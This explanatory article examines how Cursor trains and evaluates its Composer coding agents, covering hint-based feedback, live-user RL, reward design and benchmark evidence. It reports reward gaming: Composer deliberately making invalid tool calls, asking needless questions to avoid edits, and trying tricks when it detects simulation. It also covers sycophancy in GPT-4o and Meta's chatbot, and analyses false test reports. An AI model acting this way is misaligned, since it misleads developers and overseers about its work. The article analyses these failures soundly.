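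1. **Read the whole rollout, including the outcome, before choosing a message.** In the customer-service example, the immediate result pointed to the invented name, while the full record revealed the wrong choice of tool. In the export example, the full record shows that the faulty report began with a missing search.

2. **Choose the turn where the agent could first have done better with what it knew.** Yeo and colleagues corrected at most three turns per rollout, and their feedback helped about three times as much before the faulty turn as at the start on BFCL v3. The agent in the export example knew that it was editing a shared function, so the hint goes before the turn in which it moved on without searching.

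3. **Name the problem and the next action, but leave out the answer.** A suitable hint is "You changed a shared function. Search for other code that uses it before you finish." The hint "The nightly email job uses this function too" gives away what the search should find. Complete demonstrations made Liu and colleagues' agents worse, and *OPRD* excludes reminders that reveal the correct patch or add requirements to the task.

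4. **Leave the good parts of the message alone.** If a hint has to discuss the wording of a report, it should quote the sentences that are right and change only the faulty one. Kara and Ersoy's teacher marked down correct steps when the critique didn't repeat them.

5. **Test the hint before training on it.** Besides checking that the hint prompts the missing search, the developer should try it on a task where the agent changed a function that nothing else uses and has already checked. If the hint still prompts another search, it is teaching a reflex, much like the stock phrases that Shen and colleagues found.

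6. **Keep the reward for the whole rollout, and test the trained model on unfamiliar tasks.** The reward can correct early choices that no hint addresses, as the two-step example shows. The tests should track success, length and expressions of doubt together, because Kim and colleagues' models gave shorter, more confident answers while becoming less accurate.

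## Learning from live users

A grader or a simulated user can only estimate how a developer would react to an agent's work. Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of actual developers, a method it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a training environment can closely copy a developer's computer, but the person using it is much harder to copy. Real sessions avoid the error that a simulated user introduces. They also avoid the problem of the model gaming a simulation. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward there.

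Live users are especially useful for training effort calibration and communication style, because often only they know whether a search was worth the wait or an explanation made sense.

### The five-hour cycle

Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. Cursor serves it to developers who use Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards. After collecting billions of tokens from these sessions, it uses the rewards to update the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including CursorBench, and deploys it if the update hasn't made the model significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

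A developer who rejects an edit in the morning can affect only the version of the model that Cursor serves later that day. The model doesn't learn during a session, despite the method's name.

The method also can't turn a bad model into a good one. Cassano pointed out that developers won't use a poor model, so they won't give it any feedback. Failed attempts in live sessions spoil somebody's work instead of just wasting computing time, as they would in simulation. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, then uses live sessions to improve a model it is already willing to release.

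### Why the data must be fresh and the batches large

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a small model that predicts a developer's next edit as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that the need for fresh data comes from the rule for estimating which change to the weights will raise the average reward. In its usual form, the rule is

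∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇ ln π(a | s)]

where J is the average reward, s is the situation, a is the action the model took, R is the reward it earned, and ∇ marks the direction of change in the weights. E is an average over the actions of the current model. Once the weights change, the recorded sessions come from a different model, and the estimate is no longer correct.

Suppose a model edits immediately on 80 of 100 vague requests and asks a question on the other 20, and users reject many of the edits. An update then reduces the immediate edits to 50 per 100 requests. If Cursor trained on the same sessions again, the data would still contain 80 edits, and training would discourage editing as if the model had not changed. The model might end up editing less than users want. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

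A developer can correct for old data by weighting each rollout by how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the old model was. But these weights become unmanageable for long rollouts. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher, the rollout's weight is about 21,000.

Cassano said that live training uses only data from the current model, which leaves processors idle for long periods. By contrast, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes simulated training in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the model, and the system tolerates slightly outdated data.

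Batches have to be large because users' reactions are noisy and each live request produces only one rollout. In simulation, Cursor can compare several attempts at the same task, so an attempt that fails where most succeed is clearly poor. When a live user rejects an edit, the agent may have done badly, the task may have been very hard, or the user may have changed their mind. Cursor can separate these causes only by averaging over many sessions.

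For example, suppose an accepted edit earns a reward of 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and users accept 70% of edits. If a different way of working would raise this to 71%, Cursor would need about 17,000 sessions with each way of working before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error.

### The published results

Jackson and colleagues report one set of results from A/B testing, which compares outcomes between users given different versions. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%.

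They don't give sample sizes, confidence intervals, the original rates, the number of training cycles between the versions, or whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Suppose 10% of sessions contained a dissatisfied follow-up, and a relative fall of 3.13% brought this down to 9.69%. With 10,000 sessions per version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the improvement. With a million sessions per version, it would be about 0.08 points, and the improvement would be clear. Cursor has enough users for the larger test, so the results may well be sound, but readers can't check them without the missing details.

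Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Meta more fully in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to its messages, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. A mildly trained version received 9.7% more reactions than the original, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. A more strongly trained version received 28% more, with an interval of about 19% to 37%. The intervals are wide even with this many prompts, partly because only about one message in 1,000 gets a Love reaction.

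Of Cursor's three figures, only the fall in latency bears directly on effort. It probably reflects less wasted work, since more edits survived and fewer users complained. But an average over all tasks can't show whether Composer 1.5 learned to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

Cursor has published no results of this kind for Composer 2.5, and the launch post doesn't mention real-time RL. The Composer 2.5 product page says that Cursor trains "Composer" on real user interactions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day, but it doesn't specify a version. Cassano said that live training was under way shortly after the release of Composer 2, so Cursor probably used it on Composer 2.5 too. If so, the model may have kept changing after May 2026 under the same name, and two developers who tried it a month apart may have used different checkpoints.

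### What kept code and users' replies can measure

In their post on Cursor's harness, Heule and Katz describe two measures of how well the agent does in live use. One is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's proposed code changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, Cursor uses a language model to judge from the user's reply to the agent's first output whether the user was satisfied. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, but probably didn't if the user pastes in a stack trace.

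The Keep Rate doesn't cover sessions in which the agent only answers a question or writes a plan. It can also be misleading about code, because developers keep faulty code they haven't examined and delete good code when their plans change. If an agent writes 200 lines and the developer rewrites 20, the rate is 90%, whether the developer renamed variables or replaced the only part that mattered. It also favours caution, because a one-line change is easier to keep than a large one that solves the whole problem.

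A user's reply contains information about the agent's communication that can't be learned from whether the user kept its code. The user may write that an explanation made no sense, or ask why the agent took so long. But many unhappy users will fix the code themselves or close the editor without replying. A user who moves on to the next feature may not have discovered a fault in the last one. A user who pastes in a stack trace may be reporting a fault in the agent's work or asking about a different problem.

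Each measure catches some problems that the other misses. If a user thanks the agent but deletes its code an hour later, the Keep Rate reflects a problem that the reply didn't. Neither measure detects a fault that the user never finds.

Heule and Katz present both as ways to test changes to the harness. For example, they tried a more expensive model for summarizing the agent's context and dropped it because it made almost no difference to quality. Cursor has not said whether it also uses these measures as training rewards. Jackson and colleagues say only that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, and Cassano mentioned signals that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. The two behavioural measures in the Composer 1.5 test closely resemble those of Heule and Katz. If Cursor trained the model on the same measures, the test would show that training had raised them, but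 it would be weaker evidence that the model had become more useful.

### Two ways Composer gamed the reward

In live training, Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first was to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call from the training data, so Composer received no negative reward for those tasks.

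Discarding these examples meant that training never discouraged broken calls, though it didn't reward them directly. Suppose users accept only two in ten of the agent's edits on some kind of task. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average is −0.6, so training makes the agent's usual attempts less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other responses, and some of it could go to broken calls. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. It hasn't said whether it also rewarded the agent for admitting that it was stuck, which would be more useful to the developer than a broken call.

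The second trick was harder to recognize because it looked like good communication. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a "quirk" in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

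Invented values show how this can happen. Let an accepted edit earn 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept the edit, editing earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If p is the probability that the user accepts an edit, the expected reward for editing is 2p − 1, which is above 0 only if p is above 0.5. If asking a question earns 0, the model learns to ask whenever rejection is more likely than acceptance, even if the request is perfectly clear. If a question earns −0.3 instead, editing is better whenever 2p − 1 is above −0.3, which lowers the threshold for p to 0.35.

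Cursor's actual reward must have been more lopsided than this, because in the example the model still gains by editing when it is fairly confident. Giving an accepted edit 0 instead of 1 is one way to create an incentive that never reverses. The expected reward for editing is then −(1 − p), which is negative unless acceptance is certain, so asking a question is always the safer choice.

A fixed penalty for questions can discourage useful ones. Suppose the agent's first guess has a 40% chance of acceptance and the user's answer would raise this to 90%. Guessing has an average reward of −0.2 and asking has a reward of −0.3, so the agent guesses. If the reward also included the edit that follows the question, asking would average 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the agent would ask. A question that didn't improve the edit would still lower the reward by 0.3. This version discourages only needless questions,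 but Cursor would have to wait for the user's answer and the next edit before it could calculate the reward.

Cursor says that it modified the reward and stabilized the model's behaviour, but it has not published the change.

Its Tab model had to solve a similar problem. Tab can either show a suggestion or stay silent, and unwanted suggestions distract the developer. In the simplified reward that Cursor published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. The average reward for showing a suggestion is

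0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show it only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. GitHub's Copilot had handled the problem differently, with a separate small model that scored each situation on 11 features. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself, because Tab had already learned a rich representation of the code.

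The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If developers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For instance, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, 100 suggestions would have become 79, with about 30 accepted both times and rejections falling from 70 to 49. The model had learned to leave out mostly suggestions that developers didn't want.

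This is a very simple form of effort calibration, and it worked because the developer loses almost nothing when Tab makes no suggestion. A question from Composer takes up the developer's time and leaves the work undone, so it shouldn't get the same reward as a withheld suggestion.

### Does rewarding satisfaction breed flattery?

Users can be satisfied with a response because it is pleasant rather than correct. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited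 flattery. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The checks before release did not prevent it. OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

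In the Meta experiment, a similar effect grew as the weight on users' reactions increased. The version trained with a low weight lost 4% on Meta's measure of helpfulness, and the version trained with a high weight lost 16%. Both became more cheerful. Users often leave a Love reaction when they say goodbye, and the high-weight version began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer, by contrast, had learned to ask too many, so whether a model asks too many questions or too few depends on which moments in a session produce rewards.

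More recent research suggests that people don't have a general preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three collections of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. This 8.6-point gap is small, and some of it is harmless, because a model should agree with a user who is right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning that users slightly preferred to be corrected. How a company collects feedback therefore affects whether that feedback rewards flattery.

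Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training on human preferences in which a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If two behaviours have fixed rewards that differ by d, the best policy multiplies the odds of the higher-reward behaviour by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent accepts a developer's wrong diagnosis 20% of the time before training, and accepting it gets 0.1 more reward than correcting it. The best policy then accepts it about 40% of the time if β is 0.1, and about 65% of the time if β is 0.05.

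Coding gives some protection against flattery, because an agent that accepts a wrong diagnosis will usually write a fix that doesn't work, and the developer will soon report the same error again. Meta's largest increases in Love reactions came from role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where there is no code to test. Flattery is more likely to be rewarded when a coding agent's work doesn't produce code to run, such as when it reviews a design, judges a plan or explains why the developer's approach is reasonable. A reward based on whether developers keep the code would miss most of this flattery, and one based on satisfied replies might encourage it.

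After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. Both are difficult with a new checkpoint every five hours. Each of Cursor's updates is presumably small and easy to reverse, but the changes can add up. If every checkpoint made the agent 0.1 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, no comparison with the previous checkpoint would reveal it, yet at four checkpoints a day the increase would reach 12 points in a month. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the drift if one of the evaluations measured agreement with mistaken users.

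### Faults that users cannot see

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, since every step from data collection to scoring may have a weakness. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it must be better.

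The last point is true by definition, but both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward did not capture what users want. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance couldn't affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor caught the needless questions "through monitoring", which apparently means it noticed the falling rate of edits. Its examples therefore show that live training needs engineers who watch the model's behaviour as well as users who react to it.

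The argument is strongest for faults that developers notice quickly, such as code that crashes, edits to the wrong file or a long wait for a simple answer. It also covers false reports that developers catch. It is much weaker for faults that developers notice late or never.

Suppose the agent in the export example changes the shared function in 100 sessions without testing the nightly email job. If it reports this each time, 15 developers hold back the change to investigate. If it instead claims that all tests pass, only five do. With a reward of 1 for a kept edit and −1 for a rejected one, the honest report scores an average of 0.70 and the false one 0.90. Training therefore favours the false report, even though users respond sensibly to what they read in both cases.

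Meta's experiment gives some evidence that an agent can earn the same reaction from users by sounding right as by being right. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users sometimes left a Love reaction because they thought an answer was correct.

Cursor could wait longer before calculating the reward. By the next morning, the email job would have run, and some developers would have reversed the change. But Cursor would have updated the model several times by then, so the sessions would come from an older version. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come later and less often, but to be clearer, as agents take on longer tasks in the background and developers return every few hours to judge a finished result. That would still be too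 early to detect a fault that takes a week to appear.

Checking the agent's claims about tests automatically would be faster than relying on the user. A program can compare the claims with the command log as soon as the session ends and reduce the reward if they don't match. Cursor already uses AI agents to monitor simulated training, but it has not said whether it checks live sessions the same way before turning users' reactions into rewards.

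## Checking the result: what is known of Composer 2.5's effort and communication

A model's average token use can't show whether it calibrates its effort. Two hypothetical models that attempt equal numbers of easy and hard tasks could both average 14,000 tokens per task, even if the first spends 14,000 on every task and the second spends 4,000 on each easy task and 24,000 on each hard one. A leaderboard with one token count per model would list the same figure for both, although only the second adjusts its effort to the task.

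Even the second model is calibrated only if the extra tokens help. Suppose it solves 60% of the hard tasks. If it would solve only 45% when stopped at 14,000 tokens, the last 10,000 add 15 percentage points to its solve rate. If it would still solve 60%, those tokens are wasted. Easy tasks need a check of whether more tokens would raise the solve rate, because a model that stops after 4,000 tokens may be efficient or may have skipped necessary work.

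### A test for calibrated effort

A better test sorts tasks by difficulty, plots effort and success for each group, and then varies the effort to see how success changes. The table gives invented results for a well-calibrated model. Difficulty is measured by the share of other models that solve each task.

| Other models that solve the task | Tokens per task | Success | Success if stopped at half the tokens | Success if told to keep working |
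|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 4,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 40–80% | 11,000 | 75% | 55% | 77% |
| Under 40% | 24,000 | 40% | 25% | 42% |

In each group, halving the effort would lower the model's score by 15 to 20 points, while more effort would raise it by only one or two. If the last figure in the bottom row were 60%, the model would be giving up too early on hard tasks. If the figure before it were 39%, half of the model's work on those tasks would be almost useless.

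Tasks can't be sorted by difficulty using the tested model's own token use, because effort would then rise with difficulty by definition. Human ratings of difficulty are imperfect too. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for which experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need. The ratings agreed only weakly with the tokens used, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the problems rated at more than an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Agents may be putting the wrong amount of effort into these problems, but some problems that are hard for people may also be easy for a model.

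The same experiment shows why each task needs several runs and why successes and failures should be plotted separately. When a model attempted a problem four times, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model. An agent's effort can therefore rise with difficulty simply because it gets stuck more often.

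In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) concluded that a model's effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that adapts to difficulty. They compared costs on tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, where extra spending brought no extra success. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks in whole codebases, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. None of the eight models they tested was a Composer model.

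Weinberger and Hozez came closer to the full test with Claude models in Claude Code. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.0 turns and 18 seconds on simple tasks, compared with 34.8 turns and 227 seconds on hard repository tasks. On the hard tasks, extra high effort cost 2.4 to 4.5 times as much as low effort. It solved six tasks that low effort had failed and failed one that low effort had solved, a difference that could be due to chance.

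Cursor lists Composer 2.5 with a single configuration and no effort levels, so a tester would need other ways to vary its effort. The tester could save the code after every step, as Cim and colleagues did, to check whether the model could have stopped sooner. They could also ask it to continue after it stops, to check whether it stopped too soon.

### The "effort curves" figure

The launch post has a figure captioned "Composer 2.5 effort curves", which sounds like the result of such a test. It is probably the launch chart described by Build Fast with AI, a site that reviews AI products. That chart plots CursorBench 3.1 scores against average cost per task. Claude Opus 4.7's curve runs from about 64% and $11 per task at maximum effort to about 61.5% at its default level.

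If this is the right chart, the curves come from rival models' effort settings, and each point is an average over all tasks. Such a chart can help a buyer choose a model, but it can't show whether Composer 2.5 works less on easy tasks than on hard ones.

### Cursor's own scores and token counts

CursorBench 3.1 is the best source for comparing Composer 2.5 with Composer 2, because Cursor tested both on the same version. The table shows results from the leaderboard that Cursor (2026) published in June, including those for Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor trained both Composers from.

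| Model and effort level | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 | 9,446 | 30 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | 14,163 | 40 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | 15,152 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, medium (default) | 59.2% | $2.22 | 9,065 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 | 17,905 | 46 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high (default) | 61.6% | $7.11 | 43,942 | 72 |
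| Opus 4.7, max | 64.8% | $11.02 | 62,989 | 96 |

Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 while using 7% more tokens and about 8% fewer steps. It was therefore more efficient, since its average effort was nearly the same. But a model that had only become better at coding could produce the same figures without distributing its effort any differently.

GPT-5.5 at its default level used 40% fewer tokens than Composer 2.5 but cost four times as much, mainly because its tokens are more expensive, so Composer 2.5's low cost is not a sign of low effort either.

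The token column also leaves out most of the agent's input and probably counts only output tokens. At $15 per million, the highest price Cursor charges for any Composer 2.5 token, 15,152 tokens would cost $0.23, less than half of the $0.55 listed.

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 had scored 61.7% and 73.7%. Cursor gives no token counts for these two public benchmarks.

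### Scores from different versions

Cursor has changed CursorBench several times, so scores from different versions can't be compared. When it released Composer 2, Cursor reported a score of 61.3% on the version then in use. The same model scored 52.2% on version 3.1, which added problems on understanding code, finding bugs, planning and reviewing. Composer 2.5's 63.2% is an 11-point gain over that score, but would look like a 2-point gain if compared with the original 61.3%.

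Version 3.2 added problems on following instructions and using advanced tools. Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% on it, at $0.44, 14,286 tokens and 33 steps per task. This doesn't necessarily mean it is worse than Composer 2, which scored 61.3%, because other models' scores also fell between versions 3.1 and 3.2. In a copy of the July leaderboard on the benchmark-tracking site LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at medium effort fell from 59.2% to 53.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort matched Composer 2.5's 56.1% in almost the same number of steps but wrote twice as many tokens.

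On version 4.0, Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at 27.7%, with $0.68, 17,347 tokens and 41 steps per task. It ranked 73rd of 81 combinations of model and effort level. Models with similar scores produced very different amounts of output. Sonnet 5 at medium effort wrote 39,114 tokens per task and scored 28.0%, while GPT-5.6 Terra at medium effort wrote 7,307 and scored 27.6%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort wrote slightly fewer tokens than Composer 2.5 and scored 43.7%. The leaderboard for Cursor's latest version, 4.1, no longer includes Composer 2.5.

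The move from 3.2 to 4.0 is a rough test of calibration. Cursor introduced long problems in 4.0, and every model tested on both versions scored far lower on 4.0, so the average task was evidently harder. The table compares how much more the models wrote on 4.0 than on 3.2.

| Model and effort level | Score on 3.2 | Score on 4.0 | Tokens on 3.2 | Tokens on 4.0 | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
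| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | 14,286 | 17,347 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 60.0% | 31.1% | 9,747 | 10,111 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 63.5% | 35.7% | 13,867 | 16,174 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 28,320 | 42,944 | 52% |
| Sonnet 5, medium | 52.4% | 28.0% | 26,200 | 39,114 | 49% |

Composer 2.5 worked modestly harder on the harder problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort showed almost the same increase. A larger increase would not necessarily have helped, since Sonnet 5 wrote about 50% more on the harder problems and still lost nearly half of its score. The comparison is crude because the kinds of problem changed along with their difficulty, and Cursor may have changed the harness or the Composer 2.5 checkpoint between the two tests.

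### Time, cost and tokens in outside tests

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, combines three benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index. According to the company's *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026), published two days after the launch, the model scored 62 on the index, compared with 48 for Composer 2. Only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at higher effort levels scored higher, with 66 and 65, and they cost more than $4 per task, compared with $0.07 for Composer 2.5.

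Most of the 14-point gain came from a set of hard repair tasks, on which the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two scores rose by 2 and 3 points.

The standard version of Composer 2.5 took 9.3 minutes per task, and the Fast version, which costs about six times as much, took 6.7. Cursor says both have the same intelligence. Time is therefore a poor measure of the model's effort, because it also depends on how fast Cursor's computers run the model.

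Amplifying's *Cursor* (2026), a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, reproduces the index's June figures with token counts. Composer 2.5 used 1.4 million tokens per task and Composer 2 used 1.7 million. The total can be lower for Composer 2.5 even though it wrote more on CursorBench, because the index also counts the tokens an agent reads, and an agent rereads its earlier context at every step. If that context averages 35,000 tokens, three fewer steps avoid 105,000 tokens of rereading, far more than the extra 1,000 or so that Composer 2.5 wrote. A length penalty that penalizes turns would encourage this reduction, though better coding skill would also produce it.

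By August, the model's score on the index had dropped to 38, again because the test had changed. According to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis had replaced the hard repair tasks with DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, and had begun to require a perfect answer on the questions about code. Its *Claude Code vs. Cursor CLI* reports that Composer 2.5 averaged $0.09, 10.4 minutes and 3.7 million tokens per task on this version. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at medium effort both scored 47.

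Composer 2.5 used about 2.6 times as many tokens per task in August as in June, and GPT-5.5 used about 2.7 times as many. These ratios are approximate because Artificial Analysis changed how it counted some agents' tokens between the two months, but they suggest that Composer 2.5 worked more when the tasks became longer, as Cursor claims it does. The extra work achieved less than GPT-5.5's, since Composer 2.5 solved only 16% of the DeepSWE tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 37%.

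### Effort by difficulty in *Agents' Last Exam*

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which sorts its tasks into three tiers of difficulty, is the closest thing to an independent test of Composer 2.5's calibration. The agents ran in Cursor's harness and could operate programs with graphical interfaces. The token figures appear to be totals for each tier, so the table shows them divided by the number of tasks.

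| Model in Cursor | Easiest tier (67 tasks) | Middle tier (55 tasks) | Hardest tier (38 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 1.4 million tokens, 34.3% passed | 2.4 million, 18.2% | 4.0 million, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 million tokens, 32.1% passed | 0.7 million, 20.0% | 1.7 million, 2.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7 million tokens, 29.9% passed | 4.1 million, 20.0% | 3.2 million, 2.6% |

Of the three models, only Composer 2.5 steadily increased its effort with difficulty. If the published figures are averages instead of totals, the increase is smaller, from 95 to 152 million tokens.

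This is the pattern Cursor describes on its product page, but it satisfies only half of the test. Composer 2.5 used the most tokens on tasks it never passed. It may have made useful progress on some of them, since its average partial score in the hardest tier was 8.8 out of 100, but GPT-5.5 scored 10.7 with less than half as many tokens. The steady rise in token use could mean that Composer 2.5 was persistent or that it kept going after it was stuck.

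The recorded hours don't rise with difficulty. Composer 2.5 took about 2.4 hours per task in the easiest tier, 0.7 in the middle and 1.6 in the hardest. GPT-5.5 also took longest per task in the easiest tier, so the cause is probably the tasks or the testing setup, not how either model judges difficulty.

Another outside test, *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), ran Composer 2.5 in Cursor's command-line agent on electrical engineering tasks. It gave GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model the same instructions, but ran each of the three models in a harness from a different developer. The comparison therefore measures each model together with its harness and can't isolate the model's own judgement of effort.

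### Why no gain can be traced to one method

Composer 2.5 is clearly better than Composer 2 at coding, on both Cursor's benchmark and the independent one. The cause is much harder to identify because Cursor changed the amount of training, the tasks and the methods together. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of steps, and Cursor has not published a separate test of the hints on Composer 2.5.

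The harness can change the results too. LLMReference notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, Cursor attributed part of that model's CursorBench score to better prompts and harness changes. Outside testers can't separate the harness's effect from Composer 2.5's own performance, because Cursor offers the model only in its own editor and command-line tool. Live training may also have changed the model between tests.

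CursorBench is also weakened as evidence because Cursor chooses the tasks, runs the tests and sells one of the models. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Cursor published the version on which its model came 73rd. But other sites that list the scores don't confirm them. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, takes its CursorBench results directly from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor warns that small differences between scores may not be meaningful, and it gives no margins of error.

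### Communication without a score

Cursor has published no communication score for Composer 2.5. CursorBench 3.2 and 4.0 include problems on following instructions and understanding intent, which overlap with two of Cursor's five targeted evaluations, but the leaderboard combines all the results into one number. Cursor's published figures on dissatisfied follow-up messages are for Composer 1.5.

The nearest independent measure is SWE-Atlas-QnA, the part of the Artificial Analysis index in which agents have to trace code and explain what it does. Graders mark each answer against a list of criteria, and under the current rules an agent fails if it changes the project's tracked files. In May, Composer 2.5 scored 72% and Composer 2 scored 69%. In August, under stricter marking, Composer 2.5 scored 31%, between GPT-5.5 at 28% and Opus 4.7 at 34%, all in Cursor's harness. It therefore answered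 these questions about as well as two models that were far ahead of it on DeepSWE. But the marks depend on whether an explanation covers the right facts, so an answer can score well and still be tedious or hard to follow.

### What users reported

In its feedback thread, Cursor asked users for their impressions of the model's communication, effort calibration and tool use.

The user who had needed four attempts to get a thorough answer returned after a couple of hours and called the release a meaningful update. They mostly discussed mechanical and chemical engineering problems, and valued a model that would think along and wasn't antagonistic. They also suspected that Composer 2 had been getting worse in the weeks before the launch. A real or perceived decline would have made the new model look better by comparison.

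Another user praised the model for analysing the problem before making changes and verifying them afterwards. But the model also made beginner mistakes, such as "n+1" database queries. A program with this fault might fetch a list of 100 orders with one query and then run another 100 to find each order's customer, when one or two queries in total would do. The code returns the right data, so a test of the output would pass. More checking of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, which suggests that the model lacked knowledge here rather than effort.

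A third user did about 80% of their work with Composer 2.5 but found that its plans sometimes failed. When one did, the user undid the changes, had GPT-5.5 correct the plan and returned to Composer 2.5 to carry it out.

Users had complained about both the effort and the communication style of Composer 2. In a forum thread titled *Composer 2 - Not better than 1.5!*, the first user objected to how many tokens the model spent on useless thinking, and said its "attitude" about architecture forced them to switch models before they could proceed. Another called it rude and said it lectured them on how to speak to it. A third reported that it ignored standing instructions. Cursor had trained Composer 2 with a length penalty and rewards for communication, but this had not satisfied every user.

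Together, the threads suggest that the tone improved more reliably than the effort did, but both samples are heavily self-selected. The earlier thread began with a complaint and attracted people who agreed with it, while Cursor started the later one to ask about a new release. Neither shows how common an experience was, and nobody compared the two models blind on the same request.

### Independent tests of communication

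Several published tests could have provided better evidence. In *ClarEval* (2026), which came out two months before Composer 2.5, strong coding models often asked redundant questions when a request was ambiguous. *SWE-Together* (2026) reconstructs sessions from real conversations to assess the quality of the interaction and how much human effort success requires. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to rate how easy an agent is to understand and how coherent its side of the conversation is, and the researchers checked those ratings against human ones. The benchmark's standard agents, built on the open-source OpenHands harness, rarely asked the user for information and solved the fewest problems.

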